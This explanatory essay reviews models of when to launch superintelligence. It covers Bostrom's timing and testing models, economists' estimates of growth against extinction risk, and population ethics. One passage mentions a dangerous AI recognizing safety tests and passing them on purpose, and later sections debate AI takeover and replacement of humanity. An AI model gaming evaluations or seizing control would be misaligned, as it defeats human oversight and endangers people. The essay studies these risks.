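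The recommended pauses look more exact than they are. The values 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in Bostrom's results because he assumes that safety progress slows down at those points. If the burst of progress lasted three years, many of the best pauses would be longer. The advice to hurry also depends on the burst being just as large when people have rushed to AGI with less preparation. In the model, AI can kill everyone only at launch, so a finished system in a laboratory poses no extinction risk.

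Bostrom considers that the world might become more dangerous during the pause if near-AGI systems spread bioweapons or set off a war. When he doubles the death rate for that period, the three-year pause in the example shrinks to 1.3 years.

Bostrom also models a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is and test results determine the launch date. The system's risk could start at any of seven levels from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its current risk, so one with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. The tests can identify a very dangerous system but barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. If AGI were available now and later safety progress were slow, a system that started at 1 percent would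 launch after an average of 1.4 years, and one that started at 99 percent after 8.9 years. Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait in four and shortens it in four, and it never changes the average risk at launch by more than 3.6 percentage points. Even that modest benefit assumes that a dangerous system can't recognize a test and pass it on purpose.

Nobody has full control over the launch date, and Bostrom says his numbers don't by themselves support any policy. A pause that came too early might leave people unwilling to pause again when it would do more good. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban, so AI could advance dangerously fast once the ban ended. A pause might also never end, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait a few more decades,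 each new group may postpone the launch again.

Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says any such lead is now only a few months. That would be long enough for the 3.6-month pause in the example, but the 1.3-year pause would need competitors or governments to agree.

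### How many people die during the wait

The timing model depends heavily on the annual risk of death before launch, and Bostrom's figure of 2.5 percent is too high for this purpose. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year, roughly three times the actual number.

The error comes from treating the hazard as constant. Most people face a low risk of death for decades and then a steeply rising one, so the average person can have 40 years left even though few people will die soon. A constant hazard of 2.5 percent a year also gives an average of 40 years, but 22 percent of people would die in the first ten, compared with 7 or 8 percent at today's actual death rate. The error doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never, which depends only on the average, but it greatly changes how long it is best to wait, because that depends on how many people die in the next few years.

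Replacing the 2.5 percent in Bostrom's formula with 0.75 percent, which is close to the actual annual death rate, gives a rough estimate of the effect, though Bostrom does not make this calculation himself. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the launch threshold drops from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. The best wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years if the risk starts at 20 percent, and from 9.4 years to about 20 years if it starts at 50 percent. These waits are somewhat too long, because the death rate of a fixed group rises as its members age. Once that rate reached 1 percent a year, the threshold would be about 8 percent. Even so, the best waits would be much longer than in the basic model.

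The correction matters less if a launch would quickly make life better, because then even people who survive the wait lose out. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, using 0.75 percent lowers the threshold from 24.7 percent to 15.5 percent. The case for hurrying then depends less on deaths and more on how good life with superintelligence would be, which is harder to estimate.

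### The gamble between old and young

The best launch date also depends on a person's age, which an average hazard doesn't reflect. Someone in their late eighties in a rich country has about a 10 percent chance of dying within the year. With that hazard and 10 percent safety progress, Bostrom's formula gives a launch threshold of about 48 percent. For a young adult with a hazard of 0.1 percent, the threshold is below 0.3 percent. These figures are rough too, since the young adult's hazard will rise. Both would do better with a launch at some point than with none, but a date that suits one would be too risky or too late for the other. With a launch at 18.6 percent, the young adult would accept a large risk of losing some sixty years, mainly so that older people don't miss the launch.

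Bostrom acknowledges the conflict and argues that fairness favors the old. Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The old and the sick have little time left, and people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. These groups should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving them priority brings the best date forward. Bostrom argues that this holds for the poor even though poor countries have young populations, because people in rich countries still have more years left on average. That gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years. His argument assumes that the poor would share in the benefits.

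An 85-year-old is less obviously worse off than a 20-year-old, because the 85-year-old has already had a long life. Bostrom doubts that years already lived should count against anyone. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, with only one dose available. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just for having lived less so far. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives. In rich countries, this comparison still tends to favor an earlier launch, since today's young can expect decades of medical progress and will probably live longer in total than people who are now about 80.

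Bostrom calls the view most favorable to waiting the "full cup". It holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but that living much longer adds little. This differs from the better-known idea of "fair innings", on which everyone deserves a normal span, and that span could grow if people began to live to 500. On the full cup view, most of the promised 1,400 years lose their value. The best launch date would be much later, because the old have little to gain or lose from a launch, while the young might be killed before they reach seventy.

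Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people find extra years at 85 unappealing because those years now tend to bring illness, pain and loneliness, none of which would apply to someone restored to youthful health whose friends were also staying alive. He adds that old people often want to go on living even in present conditions. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their answers are good evidence that people still want more life after seventy, but not that they would want their grandchildren to risk dying so that they could have it.

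Bostrom writes that a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but younger people might want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. That conclusion seems hasty, because the stakes are unequal. A grandchild loses most of a lifetime if a launch goes wrong, while a grandmother for whom it comes too late loses a few years at the end of an ordinary life, plus the long life she might have had. The two sides balance only for someone who gives that extra life nearly its full value.

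### If people don't live 1,400 years

According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (November 2026), Bostrom gives a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years for human lifespans but stresses that it is hypothetical, assumes an end to deaths from aging and has no clinical evidence behind it. In the paper, he calls the assumption conservative because superintelligence could also prevent accidents, infections and suicides.

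With the death rate Bostrom uses and 10 percent safety progress, the exact length of extended lives hardly affects the best launch date. The launch threshold is 18.6 percent for lives of 1,400 years, 15.3 percent for lives of 200 years, and 19.2 percent if nobody ever dies. It falls to 6.4 percent if people can expect only 60 more years, so the result depends mainly on the assumption that superintelligence would defeat aging soon after the launch. The length of life matters more with a realistic death rate of 0.75 percent, which gives a threshold of about 6 percent for 1,400-year lives but only about 2 percent for 200-year lives.

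Bostrom's quality weights are always positive, so no outcome in his model can be worse than death. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that AI might do worse than kill everyone, for instance by letting a few powerful people keep everyone else in servitude forever. Another doubted that anyone would have a reason to keep servants once machines could do every job, and the first replied that the powerful might enjoy dominating people.

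### Life extension without superintelligence

Superintelligence might not be the only way to defeat aging. One commenter complained that Bostrom models many rates of safety progress but never estimates the chance that biotechnology will greatly extend life in the next 20, 30 or 40 years. Bostrom considers the possibility only by asking what would happen if the death rate fell before launch.

He argues that people could wait much longer if aging slowed without AGI. If it became clear that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he estimates that people could spend 50 years on safety work and face less risk of dying than they now face in ten years. In his two-phase model, he lets the death rate drop to 1 in 1,400 a year when AGI becomes available. If AGI were available now with an 80 percent risk, and safety progress were slow after the initial burst, the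 best pause would grow from 6.3 years to 18, or to 34 with a discount rate of 1.5 percent. With a 20 percent risk, it would stay at 1.3 years, or grow to about five with the lower discount rate. The missing estimate therefore matters most to people who already think AI is very dangerous.

Another commenter suggested cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If a chance to live 1,400 years is worth a 97 percent risk of failure, cryonics should be very attractive, and a failure kills nobody else. Bostrom replied that current methods have a decent chance of working and may have had one for decades, yet hardly anyone signs up. He blames social obstacles, including the prospect of waking up cut off from one's former life. Low demand may also mean most people value a small chance of an enormously long life much less than his simplest model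 assumes.

Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to launch later, but says that progress has been slow so far and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to change the world's death rate. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence could speed up this progress, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come late, when the available AI would be most useful to medicine.

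## Economists' models of growth against extinction risk

Bostrom's model starts from years of life and adds their quality later. Economists usually start from income, because faster growth is the benefit they know how to model, and ask how much risk of death that growth would justify. Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford, found that it would justify very little risk for well-off people unless AI also helps them live longer.

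### A planner who decides how long to run AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who can switch on a powerful AI and later switch it off. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by about 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. For comparison, the American economy has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones chose a high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and he says he made up the risk figure.

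To keep the mathematics simple, the planner chooses the number of years in advance, and all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life to someone with consumption c, measured in years of that consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the planner should stop when v reaches 10. As people get richer, v rises because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

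How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. At a curvature of 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, and at 3, a quarter as much as the previous one.

With log utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. At a curvature of 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a total risk of 4 percent. At a curvature of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a total risk of 2 percent.

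If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature of utility, because the ratio of growth to risk is then 5, already below the value of a year of life. For a planner with log utility, doubling the yearly risk therefore cuts the acceptable chance of extinction from one in three to zero. Nobody can estimate the yearly risk precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 2, so the 33 percent figure is a poor guide to policy.

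### Why a longer life justifies more risk than a higher income

An example with a curvature of 2 shows why higher income justifies so little risk. On Jones's scale, death has a value of 0, a year at the average American's consumption has a value of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise a year's value above 7. Doubling that consumption raises the value to 6.5, which justifies a risk of death of at most 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7 percent. For someone who already consumes five times the average, doubling raises the value from 6.8 to 6.9 and justifies a risk of only about 1.4 percent.

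Now suppose that AI offers either person twice as many years at their present standard of living. If they care about later years as much as earlier ones, the offer doubles the value of their remaining life, and they should accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Jones said in a 2025 talk that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV, but people with high living standards would like more years to enjoy them.

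Jones's second model includes this benefit. The planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and the whole extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year or, in an extreme version, makes everyone infinitely rich at once. It may also cut the yearly risk of death from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest extinction risk the planner would accept.

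| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7 percent risk of extinction. Almost all of the 29 percent in the same row comes from longer lives. If AI halved mortality without speeding up growth, Jones's formula would still give about 26 percent. This is lower than the 50 percent in the small example because this planner discounts the future, so the added years count for less. An argument against delay based on Jones's model therefore depends on AI improving medicine, because growth alone would justify very little risk.

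### What waiting would change

The planner in Jones's model can accept AI's extinction risk or refuse it, but can't wait for the risk to fall. Jones acknowledges this limitation and writes that it may be best to delay AI until further safety work no longer helps.

Binder's 2021 model does allow waiting. It ignores income and asks only how to give humanity the best chance of surviving. During the wait, people face a yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, and a safe superintelligence would protect them from it. If that background risk is λ and safety work shrinks the danger of AI at rate r, the time to launch is when the danger has fallen to

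λ / (λ + r)

In Binder's model, if the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and safety progress is 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk of launching has fallen to about 1 percent. Bostrom's formula has almost the same form, but it uses a person's chance of dying instead of humanity's, so the best time to launch comes at a much higher risk.

The gap matters if the people in charge care mostly about themselves. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch once the risk fell to about 9 percent. Binder points out that a new safety technique could then do harm. If it lowered the risk from 15 percent to 8 percent, the government would launch at once, though humanity would do better to wait.

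Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of waiting to Jones's model and let the economy grow by 2 percent a year without AI. This growth alone makes the planner more cautious, because people will get richer anyway. With nearly logarithmic utility, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. With a utility curvature of 2, the planner no longer runs it at all.

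Houlden then assumed that AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year, and tested a six-month pause that cut the yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause helped only at low curvature, and only if the planner discounted the future slightly or the risk fell by the larger amount. When the planner could choose the length of the pause, the best choice in most cases was no pause, though in some it was 5 or 13 years.

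In August 2025, Houlden announced that the code for the pause lengths contained an error and that pauses were optimal in more cases once it was corrected. The correction makes sense, because a planner whose utility function has high curvature gains little from extra growth and so loses little by waiting for it. The losses that Houlden reported from six-month pauses look doubtful for the same reason. On his assumptions, with a curvature of 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, a pause that cuts the yearly risk to 0.9 percent raises welfare by about 0.2 percent. But Houlden's pauses postpone only income, and the loss from delay would be much larger if they also postponed cures.

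Slower growth might also leave people less willing to pay for safety. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, suggests that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to want to spend much on protection. Faster growth would raise the danger at first but improve the chances of long-run survival. Aschenbrenner adds that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research soon yields less and less. His argument is weaker when the growth comes from the dangerous technology itself, because the danger could come before the added wealth.

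### How much to spend on safer AI

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He relies on the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. American agencies use about $10 million. The figure is the total that a group of people would pay to prevent one death among them on average. For example, 10,000 people who would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying would together pay $10 million. At the same rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5 percent of GDP a year.

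Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so Jones suggests that similar spending to reduce AI risk could be worthwhile. He admits that nobody has shown 4 percent to be the right amount for Covid. People also had a personal motive to stay home in 2020, since it made them safer immediately, whereas nobody can protect only themselves from extinction by AI.

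The full model also accounts for how effective the spending would be. In the main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years, safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best share averaged 8.1 percent, even though he gave no weight to future generations. Including one future generation as large as the present one raised the average to 18.4 percent.

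In about a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero. In those cases, the risk was very small or money could do little to reduce it. In the main example, the best amount drops to zero if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending is only a fifth as effective.

The 15.8 percent figure seems too high by Jones's own method. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost about 1.6 years of income, or almost $90,000 per person at the level of consumption he uses. It would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The formula appears to include the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With all ten years of cost included, the same assumptions would justify spending only if the risk exceeded about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, which Jones cites as a median estimate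 among AI researchers, they would justify spending about 8 percent of GDP a year.

The smaller amounts that Jones recommends are easier to defend. In his talks, he says a third of 1 percent of American GDP, or $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. That would cost each American about $3,000 over ten years, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by just 0.03 percentage points. In an interview for Stanford's business school, he said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026).

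### Whether Jones's two papers conflict

Jones's first paper can justify accepting a 25 percent risk of extinction, while his second recommends spending heavily to reduce a risk of 1 percent. The two are consistent because a risk can be worth taking for its benefits and still be worth spending money to reduce. Jones describes whether to take the risk and how much to spend on reducing it as complementary questions. The prospect of longer lives strengthens the case for spending on safety, since extinction would then take more years from each person.

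A conflict could arise if making AI safer meant slowing it down, a possibility Jones lists in his 2025 slides. The spending model counts only lost consumption as a cost, but a slowdown would also postpone the medical benefits, which in the first paper are worth far more than growth. If AI could cut each person's yearly risk of death from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and a life is valued at $10 million, each year without it would cost $50,000 per person. Safety research that doesn't delay AI avoids that cost, so Jones's estimates for spending can't be used directly to estimate how much delay is worthwhile.

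### Who gets the growth, and when

All these models give everyone the same income, although the owners of AI companies might receive most of the gains. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones says poorer countries may accept more risk because an extra thousand dollars is worth more to them. He also worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. At a curvature of 2, someone who consumes a fifth of the American average should accept a 56 percent risk of death to double their consumption, compared with 1.4 percent for someone who consumes five times the average. The same total growth could therefore justify a large risk or almost none, depending on who receives it.

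The formula gives implausible results for the very poor. At a curvature of 2, it assigns a negative value to any life lived on less than a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Hundreds of millions of people live on far less than that, and few of them would say they'd be better off dead. Jones fitted the formula to Americans, so it can't show how much extinction risk the world's poorest people would accept.

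The assumption of 10 percent growth also looks less likely in Jones's recent work. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that growth may eventually explode, but only after a slow build-up, because production is full of "weak links". A company that writes software instantly must still wait for parts, permits and human decisions. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) endorses this view. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) traces much of the dispute between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks, and cites a related model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040. At a curvature of 2, a permanent 4 percent rise in income would justify an extinction risk of only about 0.6 percent. Growth could come much faster if AI soon removed the bottlenecks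 too.

Weak links could also expose people to the risks of advanced AI years before they see much of the income from it. Jones notes that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab, even while other bottlenecks held back growth.

### Extinction and ordinary death

Jones, like Bostrom in his simplest test, treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view could mean accepting less risk. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) give one reason to treat extinction differently from individual deaths. People can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but this doesn't protect them against extinction. Growiec and Prettner also find that the prospect of extinction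 makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it.

In Jones's model, as the planner gives more weight to later generations, the acceptable extinction risk falls toward zero if AI brings only wealth, but can rise above 90 percent if AI also halves mortality. The figure is that high partly because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a version with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50 percent.

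Both results assume that people who refuse AI now will never get longer lives otherwise. If ordinary medicine or safer AI could make longer lives possible a century later, Piper's reason for waiting would apply, and a planner who cared about all future generations would give up only one century of the benefit.

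## The case that future generations outweigh the cost of delay

The best-known argument for putting safety ahead of speed starts from how short a century is compared with how long humanity could last. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) presents the loss from delay as far larger than Andreessen or Barnett does, then argues that even this loss matters less than a small change in the chance of survival.

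### More than ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes it has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the region could hold 10^23 people. If humanity delays settling it by a century, about 10^23 possible lives are lost, or more than ten trillion a second. The loss is larger if computers can simulate people. A computer built around a star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs 10^17 or fewer, which brings the loss to about 10^29 lives a second.

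On this view, the 63 million people who die each year are a tiny part of the loss from delay, and nearly all of it falls on people who never come to exist. Bostrom still puts reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. If the future lasts one billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 percent of it, the same as the expected loss from one percentage point of existential risk. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he concludes that removing one percentage point of risk would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

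More modest assumptions lead to a similar result. If people never left Earth and ten billion of them lived in each century for a million years, there would be 100 trillion future lives. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would then save a trillion lives in expectation, compared with about 630 million deaths during a decade of delay.

Bostrom says his conclusion holds under some discounting of the future, but it would not hold at the constant 3 percent a year in his later timing model. Each year of delay would then reduce the future's value by 3 percent, so cutting risk by one percentage point would justify waiting only about four months. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, usually reject such discounting because pain in 2300 will hurt as much as pain today.

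The argument also holds only if delay lowers the total risk. It might not, because other dangers, such as engineered diseases, would continue during the delay without a safe superintelligence to prevent them (McAleese, 2022, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*).

### What Bostrom wrote in 2003 about people already alive

In a separate section of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. He first assumes that nobody alive in 2003 will live to see humanity spread through space. Each of the six billion people alive then would lose about 40 years of life if humanity went extinct. Bostrom puts this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else.

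Bostrom then argues that some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit, if medicine could stop aging. Because technological forecasts have a poor record, he thinks nobody should put the chance below about 1 percent. If extra years and greater mental powers kept adding to well-being, even a 1 percent chance of living for billions of years would be enormously valuable. A person-affecting utilitarian should therefore emphasize speed, and weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. His 2026 model quantifies that trade-off.

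This argument for speed also multiplies a small probability by a huge benefit. Anyone who distrusts such calculations when they favor future generations has the same reason to distrust this one.

### Whether it is good to arrive sooner

Bostrom treats a lost year as permanently lost, since stars burn out whether or not anyone uses their energy. The philosopher Toby Ord examines that assumption in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines every kind of progress, from science to moral norms, happening a year earlier, and finds that the value of this depends on what eventually ends humanity.

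If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance when the sun burns out, moving progress ahead by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with a year at the final, higher quality. If progress itself causes the end, perhaps through a weapon that someone was always going to invent, the end also comes a year sooner, so people lose a year at today's quality without gaining one later. If a year of life today is worth 1 and a year at the end is worth 10, moving progress ahead gains 9 in the first case and loses 1 in the second.

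Ord, who calls himself an advocate for progress, does not say which kind of ending is more likely. He argues that historians can't settle the matter by showing how much progress has improved lives, because past gains don't show whether progress will also shorten humanity's future. Economists often miss the problem because they model the future as endless.

If advanced AI will kill everyone soon after it arrives, whenever that is, a year of delay gives humanity one more year. If AI will be safe and humanity will end on a fixed date, the same delay means humanity loses a year of the best period in history. But people who want slower AI hope that safety research and institutions will keep advancing, which would be an example of what Ord calls differential progress. He thinks such progress could change how long humanity lasts, and that it might justify speeding up moral and institutional progress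 while delaying some technology.

Ord compares the quality of life at different dates without asking whether the same people are alive at each date. An 88-year-old who dies during an extra year for civilization does not benefit from that year.

### Reasons to count people who may never exist

The simplest impersonal theory in population ethics is the total view, which Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) explain in *Population Ethics*. It holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, so 100 people at a well-being level of 10 are as good as 200 people at a level of 5. On this view, creating a happy person makes the world better, just as making an existing person happier does.

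One reason to count possible people is that almost everyone already does so when the lives would be bad. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose whole life would be agony. If misery counts against creating someone, one might expect happiness to count in favor. Suppose that nearly everyone in a world flourishes, but a few people have a disease that makes their lives not worth living. If only the bad lives count, an empty world would be better. Chappell and colleagues think any theory that implies this is mistaken, since a universe full of flourishing lives is surely better than a barren rock.

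The most famous objection to the total view is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The total view implies that for any population, however wonderful its members' lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better.

Abandoning the total view does not easily avoid this conclusion. Suppose a billion people have a well-being level of 100, and another billion are added at 80 without affecting the first billion. Adding people who are glad to be alive does not seem to make things worse. Now suppose all two billion are at 91 instead. Total and average well-being are both higher than in the previous step, and everyone is equally well off. Two billion people at 91 therefore seem at least as good as one billion at 100, and repeating these steps leads to the same judgment about a vast population with lives barely worth living.

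The repugnant conclusion is less of a problem for Bostrom's argument than for the total view in general. He compares a long future of good lives with no future, and other theories also favor the long future. Someone who cares only about average well-being, for example, should want humanity to survive if later generations will live better than people do now. Other theories have serious problems of their own. In *Population axiology*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes proofs that no theory can satisfy every condition that seems obviously right.

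### Children born during the delay

Jan Narveson gave the person-affecting view its slogan, that we should favor making people happy but be neutral about making happy people. This fits most people's view that a couple who decide against having children don't wrong the children they might have had.

The difficulty is that large policies change who is born. Parfit asked how many people could claim that they would have existed even if nobody had invented railways or cars. If a couple conceived a moment later, a different sperm cell would probably be involved, and so they would have a different child. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a climate policy meant to help future people would mostly cause different people to exist. The same must be true of AI policy, which would affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children.

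In Parfit's main example, a community uses up its natural resources, so people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterward. The later people would never have been born if the community had conserved its resources, so as long as their lives are worth living, the choice was not worse for any of them. Similarly, suppose a hasty AI launch cures everyone now alive but leads to a permanent dictatorship in 2150, under which life is barely worth living. A slower launch would have led to different people, who would have been free and happy. If an outcome can be bad only by being worse for someone, the hasty launch was not wrong, a conclusion few people would accept.

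By the same reasoning, if advocates of speed count only effects on particular people, they can't count the better health of someone born in 2060 as a benefit of speed, because a delay would have led to someone else being born instead.

Children born during a delay raise a more immediate problem. More than a billion would be born in ten years, and a failed launch at the end would kill them too. Greaves describes several rules for deciding whether such people count:

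- **Presentism** counts only people who exist when someone makes the decision. A planner in 2027 would ignore a child who will be born in 2030, but in 2037 would count the same child in full. Since young people have less to gain from haste, the planner might keep postponing a launch date that had once looked best.
- **Actualism** counts everyone who ever does exist. Who that will be depends on the planner's choice, so the ranking of two launch dates can change according to which one the planner picks.
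- **Necessitarianism** counts only people who will exist whatever the planner decides. This excludes almost every child conceived after the decision, since each plan leads to different conceptions.

In a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom reaches nearly the same result as necessitarianism, but with an exception for fetuses. Greaves finds all these rules deeply implausible because each ignores people with a lot at stake. A presentist, for instance, would have no preference between a future population in bliss and one in hell. Her examples are strong evidence against the claim that only living people matter, but they don't rule out that living people matter more than future people.

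### Whether anyone can forecast the far future

Barnett argues that nobody would go to war or choose a housing policy because of benefits expected over the next billion years. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do even over twenty years. To justify delaying AI for the sake of the far future, he says, someone would have to show that the delay would have a permanent and predictable effect.

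One commenter, Charlie Guthmann, replied that some long-range questions are easier than others. Someone five million years ago who knew that humans were coming could not have predicted much about them, but might have guessed that they would dominate chimpanzees. The case for preventing extinction relies on an even simpler forecast, that an extinct species will not come back. It also relies on a much less certain one, that delay would make extinction less likely. But that forecast concerns the next few decades, and people who care only about the living also have to rely on it.

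Guthmann added that Barnett can't treat the harms of AI as unknowable and its benefits as guaranteed. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, broadly agreed with Barnett and suggested that faster economic growth makes the future harder to predict. If growth became ten times as fast, people might be able to predict only years ahead instead of decades. That would weaken Barnett's case too, because the cures he expects would come during a period of rapid change.

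### Whether living people become negligible

Barnett's moral objection doesn't depend on forecasts. In a LessWrong comment, he writes that if each of more than 10^23 possible people has significant weight, everyone alive today counts for almost nothing. He calls this a "ghastly moral stance" and says he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous.

The total view gives a living person the same weight as a future one. The living count for less in total only because they are outnumbered, as any one patient is in a health policy for eight billion people. But Barnett is right that, with 10^23 future lives at stake, the total view would justify letting a billion people die to reduce existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

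One can avoid that result and still care about future generations. Greaves notes that a theory of which outcomes are better doesn't by itself settle what people may do. Someone could agree that a secure future is the best outcome and still think it wrong to sacrifice a billion people for a tiny improvement in its odds. Chappell and colleagues describe a moderate view on which people have some reason to create good lives but a stronger reason to help those who already exist. But even if a living person counted a million times as much as a possible one, 10^23 possible people would still outweigh everyone alive. A moderate view must therefore limit how much the claims of possible people can add up to, or what anyone may do for their sake.

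Ignoring future generations is dangerous because each generation can repeat the gamble. One critic pointed out that a society willing to accept a 1 percent risk of extinction every year for faster progress would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century.

### If AI replaced humanity

In 2025, Barnett argued that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, but AIs that killed everyone might build a civilization and settle other galaxies. He agrees that this would be a disaster for the people killed, but otherwise compares it to each generation dying and being replaced by the next. If the AIs' lives were as valuable as human ones, the loss would be eight billion lives rather than 10^23, and faster medical progress might outweigh a small risk of that loss.

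Bostrom's argument still partly holds despite this, because existential risk includes a permanent loss of potential as well as extinction. An AI civilization that felt nothing, or was full of misery, would be such a loss. Barnett thinks people who doubt AI consciousness wrongly assume that only biological material can produce minds that matter. But an AI might lack experiences because of how its program works, whatever it is made of. Dylan Richardson, another commenter, suggested AI minds might exist only in brief episodes and have no interest in building a civilization. There might also be no AI successors at all. Toby Tremlett pointed out that if someone used AI to make a disease that killed everyone, the power plants would soon fail and the AIs would stop too.

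Denkenberger, a commenter on Barnett's 2026 essay, argued that the stakes are astronomical even if AIs build a civilization. They would be small only if a future run by AIs were as good as one run by humans to within one part in a billion. Barnett replied that preventing an AI takeover now would probably just postpone it, so the benefit would be some extra time under human control. Denkenberger answered that this reply holds only if humans are certain to lose control eventually, and that even a 1 percent chance of keeping it would leave an enormous amount at stake. With stakes that large, Barnett's complaint that living people no longer matter applies again.

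The size of the stakes is also no guide to which future would be better. Barnett says that without evidence about AIs' future values, people could just as well assume those values will be better than human ones. A critic replied in 2025 that people share genes and culture with their descendants, so they can expect to share many values too. Barnett answered that AIs also learn from human data. Even if AIs' values are equally likely to be better or worse than human ones, there is a reason to wait, because people who stay in control could study AI minds and later decide to let them take over, but a bad replacement could not be reversed once people had died out.

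### How to decide when unsure of both views

Many people find both views partly right. Chappell and colleagues advise these people to decide how strongly they believe each view and look for the best compromise, and conclude that anyone who isn't extremely confident in a person-affecting view should take significant steps to protect the long-term future. But different ways of finding a compromise can lead to different launch dates.

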